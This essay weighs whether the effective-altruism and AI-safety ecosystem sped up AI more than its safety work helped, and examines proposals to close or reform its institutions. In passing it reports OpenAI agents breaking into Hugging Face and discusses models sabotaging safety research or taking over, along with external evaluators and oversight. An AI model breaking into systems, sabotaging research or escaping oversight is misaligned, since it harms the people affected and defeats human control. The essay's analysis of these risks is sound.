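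Another commenter in the same discussion wrote in March 2026 that, loosely speaking, recruiting people to worry about extinction had led to the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. If that counts, he argued, capacity-building has probably done much more harm than good. Habryka replied that anyone who counts the harms so broadly must count the benefits just as broadly. He would include the ecosystem's long public record of worrying about AI for altruistic reasons, and its position as one of the few places people look to for guidance on what to do about AI. He thought these benefits might outweigh the harm from accelerating AI development.

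This is an important concession from Habryka, who is usually a severe critic, but he still found it "pretty plausible" that capacity-building had been strongly net-negative. He thought some of it was predictably very good and some predictably very bad. The bad kind sends people to places that reward them for building stronger AI or gaining personal power, while the good kind puts them in jobs that reward them for helping others understand what is happening. By his test, a university reading group would count as good and a job board full of OpenAI vacancies as bad, though a funder's annual report might list them together.

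Bergal agreed with his first point and went further. She doesn't think the acceleration took away much time for useful preparation, and expects that without the movement people would have faced the same dangers more blindly. She thinks new recruits now speed AI up much less than earlier ones did, because so much other money and talent has entered the industry. That last point is a good defence of recruiting today, but it doesn't apply to the years when the industry was small.

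### The autumn of 2026

Supporters of capacity-building have long said that its value would become clear in an emergency, and the events of 2026 came close to one. METR and Redwood investigated after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July, and METR later began examining similar incidents at Anthropic. AI company employees backed a letter, "Pacing the Frontier". In September several researchers left Anthropic with public warnings, and Dario Amodei's essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" called for slower development of the most advanced models.

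Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside the companies, that the industry coordinate its pace of progress, and that countries cooperate. Anthropic committed only to the first, the only one it could carry out alone, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. At the White House at the end of September, six large technology companies signed a voluntary accord that includes work with an independent auditor or evaluator.

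Putting this into practice has been harder. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Anthropic says that embedded evaluators will have access comparable to an employee's, so they can watch training and talk to staff. But Anthropic will pay Accenture directly, and the two companies have run a joint business group since they announced a partnership in December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that an embedded evaluator shouldn't have other significant business with the company it examines, and Accenture seems to have such business with Anthropic.

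In early October OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe the reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Balesni said former colleagues were afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed his account and said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors and would share details within weeks. Nobody outside OpenAI can easily tell who is right, but employees who fear for their jobs will tell evaluators less, whatever the evaluators' contracts allow.

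These events are good evidence that the ecosystem built something useful before most people wanted it. When the companies needed outsiders the public might believe, they turned to METR, Apollo and a few similar groups that donors had supported for years. Accenture's appointment shows that a large consulting firm can fill the same role, but also why it may do so less well. Anthropic is discussing trials with non-profits that would cover their own costs, and those non-profits will need donors who don't depend on the company's goodwill.

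The ecosystem deserves only limited credit for this, for two reasons. First, an evaluator can accurately report that a company is speeding up without slowing it down, so the promises so far have done more to increase transparency than to slow AI development. Second, Amodei helped create the race he now wants to slow. In *What just happened?*, written before the essay, Ngo complained that Anthropic's public reasoning leaves out how much Amodei's own racing at OpenAI contributed to the situation Anthropic says it is fixing. A fair count would weigh the months his group saved OpenAI against whatever safety his proposals bring.

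### Marks's reply to Ngo

Marks, the Anthropic researcher, gave Ngo the most careful reply from anyone doing the work Ngo attacks. He disputed Ngo's view of how science makes progress, then set out the argument that would make him rethink his career. He said he follows roughly the same policy as Christiano and Leike and won't claim that this time is different, so whether he should change course depends on whether they made the world worse.

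Marks doesn't think the side effects on capabilities show that alignment research was a mistake, because even excellent alignment research would help companies sell AI. Many of the faults that annoy customers are alignment faults, and he expects that a method for solving the deepest problems would fix the shallow ones too. He adds that companies still compete mainly on how intelligent their models are, which would limit how much of the race one can blame on alignment.

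Marks also thinks people forget how much worse today's systems could have been. He says current models could do a great deal of damage but mostly don't because they refrain from it, with some help from the safeguards around them. They write out something close to their reasoning in ordinary language, which people can monitor. They are also fairly useful for work that nobody can score automatically, such as investigating why another model misbehaved. An AI might instead have been very good at making money and useless for such work. Marks attributes much of this to the decision to build AI out of language models, which he considers safer than the likely alternatives.

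Small improvements matter to Marks because he hopes each generation of AI will help people make the next one safe. This works only if each generation is capable enough to be useful and none takes over or sabotages the research. A model that is slightly less inclined to sabotage therefore makes every later model more likely to be safe. Marks asked Ngo for a careful analysis of such benefits, which he said Ngo seemed to assume were close to zero. Marks didn't supply one himself, but he couldn't see how to reach a verdict without it.

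Ngo agreed that many things have gone much better than people expected. But he thinks most of them were ways "we 'got lucky'" rather than things anyone did well, so he distrusts inferring a good strategy from a good result. Marks accepted the distinction and agreed that there had been plenty of luck. Ngo wouldn't attempt the count because he doesn't trust estimates of that kind. He also warned that Marks's plan gives no clear signal when it is failing. Nobody can measure how close AI systems are to taking over, so the people following the plan could keep believing in it until an AI system takes over.

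A good result is better evidence of good strategy if people aimed for it and it wouldn't have happened without them. Marks's examples meet that standard to different degrees. Models hold back from harm partly because researchers trained them to, and RLHF was an early attempt to do that, though companies would have wanted well-behaved products anyway. Readable reasoning looks more like luck. It spread because it made models better at hard problems, and Janus, who knew about it early and worried about the consequences, kept quiet. Models' usefulness on tasks without a score probably comes mostly from training on enormous amounts of human writing, which companies had commercial reasons to do.

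Ngo's argument about luck also implies that the race after ChatGPT doesn't prove the ecosystem's strategy was bad, just as today's fairly well-behaved models don't prove it was good. Ngo avoids this difficulty by basing his case on how people reasoned, but that doesn't answer Marks's question about the consequences.

Marks compared researchers in his position to engineers who improve the aim of weapons to spare civilians, knowing that they also make their army more effective. Ngo liked the comparison and asked Marks to imagine that a group trying to prevent the First World War had invented such weapons, and that their success had attracted hundreds of billions of dollars in new arms spending. If better aim halves civilian deaths per shell but the army then fires three times as many shells, total civilian deaths rise by half.

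Marks's defence also covers only alignment research, and much of what 80,000 Hours advised for years was other work. He thinks speeding up a favourite AI company is very unlikely to be the best way to improve the world, and would instead send people to places such as METR, Redwood or a government institute, or to a company's safety team. He also doubts that safety-minded staff now gain much political leverage by joining a company.

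### A break-even calculation

A calculation with illustrative figures shows what Marks and Ngo would have to estimate. Suppose that each month by which the ecosystem brought powerful AI forward adds 0.2 percentage points to the chance of catastrophe, because people have a month less to prepare. At that rate, five extra years would lower the risk by 12 points. Suppose also that the ecosystem's safety work lowers the chance by 3 points. Then:

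break-even acceleration = 3 / 0.2 = 15 months

If the ecosystem sped AI up by less than 15 months, it reduced the risk overall. The plausible range for the real acceleration runs from about two months to three years, with the lower half more likely. At two months, the ecosystem has lowered the risk by 2.6 points. At three years, it has raised it by 4.2 points. The answer also changes a great deal with the other figures:

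| Risk added per month (points) | Risk removed by safety work (points) | Benefit of each earlier month (points) | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3 | 0 | 15 months |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0 | 60 months |
| 0.5 | 3 | 0 | 6 months |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0 | 5 months |
| 0.2 | 6 | 0 | 30 months |
| 0.2 | 3 | 0.01 | About 16 months |
| 0.2 | 3 | 0.1 | 30 months |
| 0.2 | 3 | 0.2 | None |

Anyone who thinks the world would have wasted most of the extra time should choose a low figure for the risk added per month of acceleration. At 0.05 points, the ecosystem does more good than harm even with three years of acceleration. Someone who believes alignment mainly needs years of patient thought should choose a high figure, and at 0.5 points, seven months of acceleration is enough for the harm to outweigh the good. Marks and his critics disagree mostly about the second column.

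The third column takes the risk that each month of acceleration adds and subtracts what people gain from having powerful AI sooner. If AI would prevent ten million deaths a year, each earlier month is worth about 0.01 points, and the break-even point moves by less than a month. Someone who also counts future generations would give those prevented deaths even less weight compared with extinction. Earlier progress changes the answer much only if it is worth something like 0.1 points a month, perhaps because early products alerted governments while AI was still fairly weak. At 0.2 points the gain cancels the added risk, so no amount of acceleration can outweigh the safety work. Above that, acceleration is a benefit, as Andreessen believes.

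Discounting only one side for what others would have done anyway can also reverse the result. Suppose the acceleration is 20 months and the safety work is worth the original 3 points, which together raise the risk by 1 point. If others would have caused half of the acceleration and done half of the safety work, the ecosystem is responsible for 10 months and 1.5 points, and it has raised the risk by half a point. A defender who discounts the acceleration but not the safety work counts 10 months and 3 points, and concludes that the ecosystem lowered the risk by 1 point.

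The ecosystem's total effect is a poor guide to the effect of any one member. METR could easily have a good record even if the total is bad, because it hasn't trained frontier models or spent years sending engineers to the companies that do. Funders hope that supporting many different groups will protect them from a few bad choices. A manager of the Long-Term Future Fund once wrote that he couldn't promise donors that the fund's effect was positive, and doubted that anyone could be much more than 60% or 70% sure that a particular action would improve the long-term future. If 100 independent grants each have a 60% chance of doing one unit of good and a 40% chance of doing one unit of harm, the total will be positive about 97% of the time. But if all 100 depend on the same belief being true, such as that safety research inside AI companies helps more than it speeds them up, they succeed or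 fail together, and the chance of a positive total is still 60%.

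## What is the case for closing them down?

In 2024 Habryka wrote on LessWrong that he had tried, "within the bounds of what seems reasonable", to get the EA community to shut down or disappear, and that he would probably continue. He answered one request for details by private message, so outsiders can't judge what he did. When another reader asked whether he also meant the work on poverty and animals, he said EA had many good parts and reform would be better than closure, but reform seemed unlikely.

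That is a short remark in a comment thread, and Habryka never set out the full argument in one place. To get from his doubts to closure, someone would have to accept four premises:

1. From now on, the institutions' AI work will probably do more harm than good.
2. The people who run them will not change them enough to alter that.
3. Closing them would end most of the harm, because the same people and money would not go on doing the same things elsewhere.
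4. Closure would not destroy the good work more thoroughly than the harmful work.

The first premise is about the future, because closing Coefficient Giving would not undo its grant to OpenAI. That grant matters now only as evidence of how the funder makes decisions. The premise could be true, but modest changes in the estimates of acceleration and safety benefit are enough to reverse it. Ngo offers some support for the second premise. *Did the alignment community underestimate its power* quotes him predicting that the community will repeat old mistakes by trying to make the US government take AGI much more seriously, and by giving up clear thinking about politics in order to conform. Even if he is right, the community could still stop repeating those mistakes.

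The third premise is the weakest. Several institutions in or near the ecosystem have closed or broken up since 2023, and most of their people and money stayed in the field.

### What can be closed

People who say "shut down EA" could mean any of four things, and different people have the power to do each.

| What closes | Who can close it | What can survive |
|---|---|---|
| A legal body, such as a charity | Its trustees, a court or a host university | Its projects, staff, donors and ideas |
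| A funding stream | The donor | The grantees, if another donor steps in |
| A shared name | Nobody alone, though each group can stop using it | Everything except the name |
| A social network | Nobody | Friendships, habits of thought and informal advice |

The legal body is the easiest to close, but the social network, which is the hardest, probably does more to spread the habits Ngo complains about. A researcher who defers to a friend's judgement about OpenAI will keep deferring after the charity that introduced them has closed. A funder can cut off money quickly, but a grantee with a good reputation in the network can often find another donor, who may well ask the first one for a reference.

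### An office in Berkeley

Lightcone opened an office in Berkeley in August 2021 for people working on existential risk, effective altruism and rationality. About 500 to 600 people used it, including guests. Rent, food and contractors cost about $110,000 a month, and staff time brought the total to roughly $1.4 million a year. In early 2023 Lightcone announced that it would close the office on 24 March.

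Habryka said he could no longer justify work that "pretty indiscriminately" helped everything around it to grow. He had expected the office to do good only if the surrounding ecosystem was roughly on track to solve the world's most important problems, which he had doubted before FTX collapsed and doubted much more afterwards. He thought RLHF had removed an obstacle to selling AI. He also thought the case for Anthropic depended on trusting its leaders' character, which he felt only slightly better able to judge than that of FTX's leaders. Influential people had asked him to delete or moderate LessWrong posts about, among other things, OpenAI not taking alignment seriously.

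His colleague Ben Pace also gave more ordinary reasons. Lightcone was renovating a hotel across town, and running two sites took too much travel. An office was also hard to experiment with because the tenants needed it to stay much the same. He had hoped they would help one another become better researchers, but they mostly hadn't. He also worried that he had been admitting people because they were in good standing with the ecosystem, even though he did not think they had done great work or cared much about ethics.

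Habryka's uncertainty was a good enough reason for him to stop, but it would be a poor reason to make somebody else stop. Suppose an office has a 55% chance of doing ten units of good and a 45% chance of doing ten units of harm, so that on average it does one unit of good. If its team could do three units of good some other way, they should close the office, even though it is probably beneficial. An outsider should force it to close only if they think it does more harm than good on average, and Habryka didn't claim to know that.

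Pace had contrasted projects he distrusted, including CEA and MacAskill's public career, with three he admired: MIRI, the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, and the Center for Applied Rationality, which ran workshops on reasoning. A philosopher who had been at Oxford in effective altruism's early days made the sharpest objection, which was that if talking about AI risk had sped AI up, the institutions Pace admired had done most of the talking. By Lightcone's own standards, the philosopher argued, MacAskill's career had done harm mainly where he promoted ideas he got from those institutions. Another reader answered that Pace was objecting to who benefited from the office, not saying that MacAskill had done active harm. That correction is fair, but it doesn't explain why anyone worried about speeding up AI should want the older rationalist institutions back.

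Some tenants were soon sharing an office again. FAR, a research non-profit that had its main office there, opened its own shared workspace in Berkeley in the month of the closure, and AI Impacts, another tenant, moved in. Before the closure, Pace had interviewed the heads of three resident organisations and 13 other people. He learned of benefits he hadn't known about and came away more hopeful about building something similar later.

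Lightcone kept LessWrong running and finished the hotel, which it had bought with a loan of about $16 million from Tallinn. The hotel opened as Lighthaven, a site for conferences and retreats, many of them for the same rationalists and AI safety researchers. This changed Lightcone's relationship with the ecosystem, because a host can choose individual events more easily than it can control what long-term tenants do. Of the $9.5 million in grants Lightcone received in 2022, $4 million came from FTX's charitable fund and $4.5 million from Open Philanthropy. The FTX fund collapsed, and by 2024 Lightcone could no longer get money from Open Philanthropy. Lightcone survived both the closure of its office and the loss of this funding, but losing the funding changed its position more.

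### Two closures in Oxford

The Future of Humanity Institute closed on 16 April 2024 for reasons that had little to do with whether it had sped up AI. Bostrom founded it at Oxford in 2005, and it produced much of the early academic work on AI risk. According to the institute, Oxford's philosophy faculty in 2020 stopped it from raising money or hiring, and in late 2023 decided not to renew the remaining contracts. Anders Sandberg, one of its longest-serving researchers, wrote in its final report that it had not put enough effort into university politics. The university said only that it regularly reviews how it organises research.

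Money was not the problem. Open Philanthropy had awarded the institute about £13 million in 2018, and donors who could no longer fund its growth could easily fund its former staff elsewhere. Its AI governance group had left in 2021 to become the Centre for the Governance of AI, which kept growing. Bostrom resigned from Oxford and set up his own small research organisation. Owain Evans, who had worked at the institute on making AI truthful, now leads a research group in Berkeley. But philosophers lost a place where they could spend years on strange questions without having to ship a product or please an AI company. Ngo, a critic of the ecosystem, singles out Evans's recent work as the kind of curious, scientific research he wants more of, so he has some reason to miss the institute that once employed Evans.

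Effective Ventures, whose projects included CEA, 80,000 Hours, Giving What We Can and EA Funds, had British and American arms. After FTX failed, the two arms paid its bankruptcy estate about $26.8 million, equal to everything they had received from FTX in 2022. Effective Ventures then began turning its projects into independent organisations. Staff and donors mostly went with the projects. 80,000 Hours became a separate charity, while EA Funds joined CEA and so still shares a legal entity with another project.

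The break-up of Effective Ventures made each project safer from the others' mistakes. When a single charity houses a career adviser and a grant-maker, a lawsuit over one can freeze the other's bank account. Separate boards can also disagree in public. But the separation did not reduce the amount of AI work anyone did, and it wasn't meant to. 80,000 Hours announced its turn towards AGI in the same year it became independent. Someone who believes the first premise would have to conclude that the break-up improved management but failed to stop the harm.

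None of these closures removed the most harmful institution. Oxford closed the Future of Humanity Institute because of how it fitted into a faculty. The managers of the Long-Term Future Fund closed it for practical reasons. Habryka had guessed that the fund was "probably still overall doing good things", though he thought another of EA Funds' grant-makers needed very substantial reform. Institutions tend to close when they run out of allies or energy, which is unlikely to happen to a group that steadily supplies engineers to wealthy companies.

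### Dropping the name

In August 2026 Ngo proposed a form of closure that requires no legal action. He wrote that it was time to give up on "alignment research" as a rallying cry because the term had become too corrupted. He thought "AI safety" was even worse, and now useful mainly for describing a group of people who know one another. He still believes the alignment problem is real and extremely important, and that most progress on it comes from people close to the existing community. But he objects to promoting the whole field, or deferring to its consensus, when it contains so much harmful and deceptive work.

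Marks restated this objection as it applied to him. Even if his research at Anthropic makes AI safer, doing it under the name of AI safety lends credibility to everyone else who uses the name, including people whose work mostly makes models more capable. A donor or student who can't tell the two kinds of work apart will support both.

Ngo hopes a few brave people will become emotionally, socially and financially independent of the field and rethink what went wrong. He told one critic that people in alignment had a duty to find an alternative "or else to go sit on a beach somewhere". The critic disagreed with the premise that the field does more harm than good. In the critic's view, much of its work was valuable and the good clearly outweighed the bad, so quitting would leave the world worse off.

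Dropping the name would also hurt some groups much more than others. A frontier company can pay for the same experiments under any heading, because the results improve its product. An independent evaluator funded by donations needs donors to recognise what it does. Open Philanthropy's change of name to Coefficient Giving shows how little a name has to do with the money, since the same couple went on funding the same causes. Ngo's advice is probably most useful to people deciding what to recommend. A career adviser who stops recommending "alignment research" in general has to say which research, at which organisation, and why.

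### A patchwork instead

In his essay *Do not conquer what you cannot defend*, Habryka imagines that without effective altruism, LessWrong and AI safety, there would be a "confusing patchwork of metaphorical city-states". He thinks this patchwork would achieve less, but its parts would not all fail together and it would attract fewer people looking for power. Defenders of the ecosystem often ask whether the world would be better without it. Habryka thinks they picture the wrong alternative, because his friends imagine nothing in its place and so prefer what exists.

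In one of his parables, a scientist's ideas start a new field. Researchers join it to publish and work on the easy problems next to hers. She doesn't think it is her job to stop them, and 20 years later the hard problems are still unsolved. Habryka sees something like this in AI safety. He estimates that, weighted by talent, more than half the people in the field work at frontier companies, so the field's sense of how hard alignment is depends on what is convenient for those companies. He thinks it plausible that the world would be better off if several existing fields studied the problem on their own terms. Researchers in those fields would probably reason worse, but it would be harder for a company to capture all the fields.

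Some invented figures show when he would be right. Suppose a single movement does ten units of good unless somebody captures it, and the chance of capture is 20%. Ten separate groups, each with the same chance of capture, would do six units of good between them if none were captured, and each does as much harm when captured as it would have done good. On average, the separate groups do 0.8 × 6 − 0.2 × 6 = 3.6 units of net good. The single movement does 8 units minus a fifth of whatever harm it does when captured. The separate groups are therefore better only if a captured movement does more than 22 units of harm, over twice the good it would otherwise have done. A captured movement could do that much harm, because a large movement can lend a company its reputation and its recruits, but it isn't obvious that it would.

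Commenters on *Do not conquer what you cannot defend* questioned whether small groups are harder to capture. One pointed out that conquerors have usually found divided peoples easier to control, as the Spanish did in the Americas. Habryka answered that a loose movement, which follows whoever has the most prestige, has no way to make decisions together and is also easy to take over. He said he would feel a lot better if the movement had formal membership and something like courts. Another commenter thought the ecosystem was already a patchwork. A third agreed with Habryka's diagnosis and said that effective altruism should have declared "ideological bankruptcy" long ago, then started over or retired.

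Habryka's replies weaken the case for closure, because a group with members and courts would be more organised than the present one. He says people should build only as much power as they can keep from being corrupted, either by building less or by better guarding what they have. He admits that he leans towards building less partly because he is burned out on guarding against corruption.

The case for closure also depends on whether other fields would have taken up AI safety on their own. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* reports that until recently most academics dismissed alignment and the people worried about extinction. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, says they saw it as "very fringe", and Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of models at Harvard, compares their suspicion to how people feel about a religious recruiter. In 2015,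 then, Habryka's city-states would have been close to the emptiness his friends imagine. Transformer adds that safety research has gained ground as the idea of transformative AI has become more mainstream. Closing the ecosystem today would therefore leave a smaller gap than if it had never existed, though partly because the ecosystem spent years making the subject respectable.

### If they closed tomorrow

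The AI companies would carry on if the institutions closed, because they no longer depend on EA-linked donors for money and most of what they learned from safety researchers about training models is now common knowledge. Closing the institutions would stop whatever they still do to speed up AI development, but it would also end donor support for METR, Apollo and Redwood. Governments and consulting firms could replace some of the scrutiny these groups provide, though Accenture's business ties to Anthropic suggest the firms would be less independent.

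Partial closures have another drawback, which Habryka himself described. When a reader suggested that someone who wanted the community to "disband and disappear" should resign from the Long-Term Future Fund, Habryka replied that he had considered it but feared "evaporative cooling". In this process, the people most troubled by what a group is doing leave first, and those who remain are less likely to object, much as a liquid cools when its fastest molecules escape. Suppose 30 of 100 people are unusually careful, and 60% of them but only 10% of the others heed a call to leave. The careful people's share would fall from 30% to 16%, or 12 of the remaining 75.

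The reader fairly asked in return how long a Lightcone employee could expect to keep the job if they thought Lightcone should shut down and made decisions with that aim. Someone who hands out a community's money while hoping the community will disappear has a conflict of interest, even if he is honest about it. But the reader withdrew a downvote, conceding that punishing people for saying the group might be doing harm was a bad pattern.

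Habryka later partly withdrew. In 2025 he deactivated his account on EA's forum, saying he no longer saw how arguments made there could change AI safety research or policy. A forum staff member disagreed, and knew of at least two cases in which people with some power outside the movement had acted on something they read there. Another reader took his departure as a sign that fewer people like him would be involved in future. In *Navigating an ecosystem that might or might not be bad for the world*, a dialogue on LessWrong, one speaker wished he could ignore the ecosystem and affect the world directly, but did not feel this was possible. The other thought he should try anyway, since the ecosystem consists of what the people in it do.

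Ngo is less worried about who stays behind. He would rather have a small group with high standards than try to reform the whole community, and he thinks such a group can gain influence quickly, as the early rationalists did. He also doubts that careful people stay careful. He says that he and Kokotajlo learned at OpenAI how to deal with people who were working against them, but that most alignment researchers there became worse at it. If he is right, then in the example, the 18 careful people who left may do more good outside, and some of the 12 who stayed will stop being careful.

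The same selection happens between organisations. Closing an entire institution avoids evaporative cooling inside it, because everyone leaves at once. But managers who close an institution because somebody persuaded them it might be harmful are, almost by definition, more open to doubt than managers who keep theirs open. Astral Codex Ten similarly argues that shaming AI companies would do the most damage to the companies most capable of feeling shame. A general call for closure is therefore likely to remove the groups that least need removing, which is the main reason to doubt the fourth premise.

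Donors can also rebuild what they have closed. The Long-Term Future Fund left money for a successor with a different name. Lightcone closed an office to stop helping the ecosystem indiscriminately, but it now runs a platform, *Lightcone Commons*, that channels millions of dollars into that ecosystem. In November 2026 one of the platform's evaluators explained that he has no permanent position there and earns 2% of any money a funder chooses to direct by his ranking, from which he also pays for research. Funders can drop an evaluator whose choices turn out badly much more easily than they can replace a foundation's staff, though the fee also rewards evaluators for telling donors what they want to hear.

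A funding stream is the only item on the list that a single donor can end. Moskovitz and Tuna could move their AI budget to malaria nets tomorrow. But Tallinn would still give, and so would AI company employees with shares to donate. One commenter on Ngo's retrospective expects effective altruism to fragment further once those companies go public. Habryka might welcome a more scattered movement, but many of its new donors would have made their money from the companies he most distrusts.

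## What is the case for reforming them, and what has been tried?

A donor who can end a grant can also attach conditions to it, and reformers would try that before closing any institution. They think most of the harm came from particular practices that an institution can give up while continuing its other work. For example, 80,000 Hours stopped listing most OpenAI jobs in 2024 but kept its podcast, advisers and job board.

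They also argue that the useful work would be hard to rebuild. A new group could hire METR's researchers, but it would need time to earn the same trust. A board can try a new rule for a year and drop it if it works badly, but a charity that has dismissed its staff can't easily get them back.

The main doubt about reform is whether the people in charge will accept changes that require them to give something up, so it helps to ask who would have to make a sacrifice under each proposal.

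### Rules about money, jobs and publishing

Conflict-of-interest rules are meant to stop advisers from influencing grants to their own employers, as Open Philanthropy's advisers could in 2017. Unlike disclosure, recusal takes the adviser out of the discussion. The OpenAI Foundation's notice of Christiano's appointment includes a promise that he will recuse himself because of his work as a senior technical adviser.

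Recusal works badly when a conflict affects nearly everything a person does. In 2024 Karnofsky left Open Philanthropy's staff for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. He said it was important for people to know he no longer had a role in grants, because he was married to Anthropic's president. A reader on EA's forum replied that the conflict might matter more in a job that influenced national policy, and guessed that Karnofsky was among the ten people who would lose the most money if governments paused AI. Karnofsky answered that his wife did not plan to sell all her shares, which carried important voting rights, and that he couldn't claim to be impartial even if she did. He added that he would pause AI development if the decision were his. He was right that selling the shares would have left most of the conflict in place, and only a rule that kept him off the subject would have removed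 it.

Rules about financial interests can also leave out promises staff made to former employers. In September 2026 a LessWrong reader asked Christiano whether he had signed OpenAI's non-disparagement agreement when he left the company. He said that he had signed the standard agreement and had never discussed it publicly, but that he owned no OpenAI shares. An evaluator or grant-maker could easily ask its staff about such agreements as well as their investments.

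More funders would make it safer for organisations to displease the largest one. Late in 2024, an Open Philanthropy grant-maker explained on EA's forum that Good Ventures did not consider itself the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre AI policy work. He thought this made little difference, because Open Philanthropy could recommend such projects to other donors and had trouble finding good ones. A critic replied that fewer people would start such projects if they expected the largest donor to refuse them.

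They also disagreed about how much the other donors mattered. The critic thought Good Ventures supplied about 95% of the money that Open Philanthropy influenced. Open Philanthropy later said it had directed more than $100 million from other donors in 2024. If Good Ventures gave $600 million a year, that would put its share at about 86%. But the critic wanted to exclude money that the other donors would have given anyway, and nobody has published that figure.

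Limits on recruiting would reduce the flow of talent to AI companies. Critics have complained that 80,000 Hours still described its job listings as "handpicked" after restricting those from OpenAI, and that readers could click through to a job without learning why some people think nobody should take it. The easiest improvement would be to include the strongest objection to an employer in the listing.

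People who take such jobs could also do more to protect their judgement. A commenter on EA's forum suggested that they live well below their salary, keep friends outside the company, and announce in advance what would make them seriously consider leaving. Someone who takes home $300,000 a year and spends $75,000 saves enough each year to cover three more years of living costs, and can afford to resign. Another proposal is for donors to support people who lost income by resigning, blowing the whistle or speaking up, after considering whether the action was wise given what the person knew at the time. This would address Kulveit's complaint that restraint goes unrewarded, but only for people who did something visible.

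### Keeping dangerous results quiet

In 2018 MIRI made its research "nondisclosed by default", which meant its researchers needed a reason to publish a result. Ngo admires this because MIRI gave up prestige to do it. But secrecy made the research hard to judge. In 2020 MIRI announced that the programme it had kept private had largely failed, and outsiders could not learn much from the failure. Marks thinks secrecy holds back science for this reason.

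In the comments on *What just happened?*, a reader suggested how people could withhold an idea now and still get credit for it later. They would publish a hash, a short string of characters computed from a document describing the idea. Nobody can recover the idea from the string. Once somebody else publishes the idea, its first discoverer can release the document, and anyone can check that it produces the same string. Another commenter had considered doing this but decided it wasn't worth the effort, because proving that he had a good version of an idea would take a lot of writing and perhaps experiments. A hash also can't show that the idea would have worked.

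Nobody uses a method that MIRI withholds, but when Anthropic withholds one, it still uses the method itself and its competitors don't. Marks says he publishes less of his work than he used to, partly because some of it makes models more valuable and he would have to argue with colleagues who want to win the commercial race. He would like companies to be required to devote substantial computing power to research they publish. That would spread safety methods, but also some capabilities, so a rule against publishing "dangerous" results makes most sense for groups that won't use the results themselves.

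### Ngo's standards

Ngo asks more of individuals than of institutions. He wants people to demand honest public discussion of what went wrong, and to decide whom to work for, fund and associate with based partly on who joins that discussion sincerely. He doesn't want a central body to pass judgement, because he thinks no existing institution is reliable enough.

Ngo's main standard is that people should choose as though they were deciding for many others, because others may copy them or be reasoning in the same way. He thinks it is worse to underestimate one's influence than to overestimate it. People who followed this rule would be less likely to join a company they thought unethical to reduce its harm, or to justify racing on the grounds that they were the good guys. Ngo admits the rule is blunt. One honest safety inspector inside a company might do a lot of good, while a thousand people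 who all joined to be that inspector would mostly help the company grow. He would still rather people applied the rule too often than too rarely.

For harder decisions, Ngo wants people to say in advance which beliefs their choice depends on. If one of those beliefs proves false, they should either admit it or explain publicly why it no longer matters. He thinks Amodei should have said publicly that he intended Anthropic not to advance capabilities. Employees and outsiders could then have responded when the company started advancing them. Ngo prefers statements by individuals because no particular person has to answer for what a group said. This standard takes very little effort to adopt, and it discourages people from finding a new reason for the same job whenever the old one fails. Its weakness is that people can state their beliefs too vaguely for any event to prove them false.

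He also expects people to give up money, prestige or power at least sometimes. He gives Christiano and Irving only a little credit for leaving AI companies to work in government, since they exchanged one kind of power for another. He thinks the best evidence of integrity is having stood up to powerful people when few others would.

Finally, Ngo wants the field's leaders to write retrospectives. He gives Christiano some credit for his defence of RLHF but finds it too defensive to count as a neutral evaluation. Irving's closest equivalent is a post about why he joined the British institute. Ngo says almost none of the other most influential people, such as Yudkowsky and Karnofsky, have written one. He promises to discuss his own mistakes. People are poor judges of their own past, but they know things that outsiders don't, such as which objections they heard and dismissed. A funder could require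 a retrospective before renewing a large grant and pay a critic to reply to it.

### Putting one person in charge

The commenter who blamed the field's troubles on a lack of leadership imagined merging METR, Redwood, Apollo, MATS, Epoch, FAR, Coefficient Giving's technical safety team and several others into one organisation. Its head would allocate money and new recruits, and decide questions such as how hostile to be towards AI companies and whether to help models get better at conceptual work. Small groups could still start with grants, and the big organisation would take over the good ones after six months. He wasn't sure this would be better, and conceded that the merged organisation might be dysfunctional.

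Others in the discussion thought the field should at least consider more mergers. One said mergers are rare among non-profits. Another replied that non-profits are probably less efficient than companies because they get worse feedback, so effective altruists might do better to copy companies. Nobody answered the question of which groups should absorb which.

A merger would address duplicated work and juniors copying research they don't understand, but it would make conflicts of interest worse. MATS has alumni at AI companies and METR evaluates those companies, so a director of both who offended Anthropic would risk the evaluators' access and the trainees' job prospects. There is a better case for merging small groups that do the same kind of research. A shared research agenda that explains who should work on what, and why, would bring some of the same benefits without putting everyone under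 one boss.

### What changed after FTX

In January 2023, two months after FTX collapsed, a group of anonymous effective altruists published a very long critique called "Doing EA Better". They argued that a few donors and like-minded leaders had too much control, and that people were afraid to criticize them. They wanted lotteries to decide some grants, and funders to say which sources of money they would refuse. Their main proposal was for members to share in funding decisions. Donors had reason to resist this, since it would have taken away control of their own money. The closest EA has come to it is a vote in which users of its forum divided up a donation fund worth tens of thousands of dollars.

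Later that year Julia Wise of CEA and Ozzie Gooen, who runs a small research group, led a task force on reform. It looked into boards, conflicts of interest and ways for staff to report wrongdoing, and offered organisations non-binding advice.

Effective Ventures replaced much of its leadership. MacAskill left its British board, and so did Nick Beckstead, who had run FTX's charitable fund. Rebecca Kagan resigned from the American board in 2023 and later explained that she had disagreed with how the board and other leaders had acted before and after the crisis. She supported breaking up the charity, but also wanted an outside investigation of the whole community's relationship with FTX, with public findings. The Mintz investigation had a narrower purpose, and its full report remains private. Although the movement had just suffered from being too close to one rich company, in 2024 CEA chose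 Robinson, a trustee of another, Anthropic, as its chief executive.

Open Philanthropy had begun advising more donors before it renamed itself Coefficient Giving, and it presented the change as part of a plan to work with many donors through funds for particular causes.

| Reform | What people promised or proposed | What they did | What is unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Doing EA Better" | Shared control of grants, lotteries, limits on sources of money | Forum users voted on a small fund | Whether critics feel safer now |
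| Reform task force | Advice on boards, conflicts and whistleblowing | Published advice | How many organisations follow it |
| Effective Ventures' boards | New trustees and independent projects | Replaced trustees and spun off projects | What the full Mintz report contains |
| Coefficient Giving | More donors and shared funds | Directed over $100 million from other donors in 2024 | Whether those donors decide independently |

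The last of these unknowns matters most for AI. If ten new donors follow the same staff's recommendations, the grantees depend less on one couple not changing their minds but are still just as exposed to the staff's mistakes.

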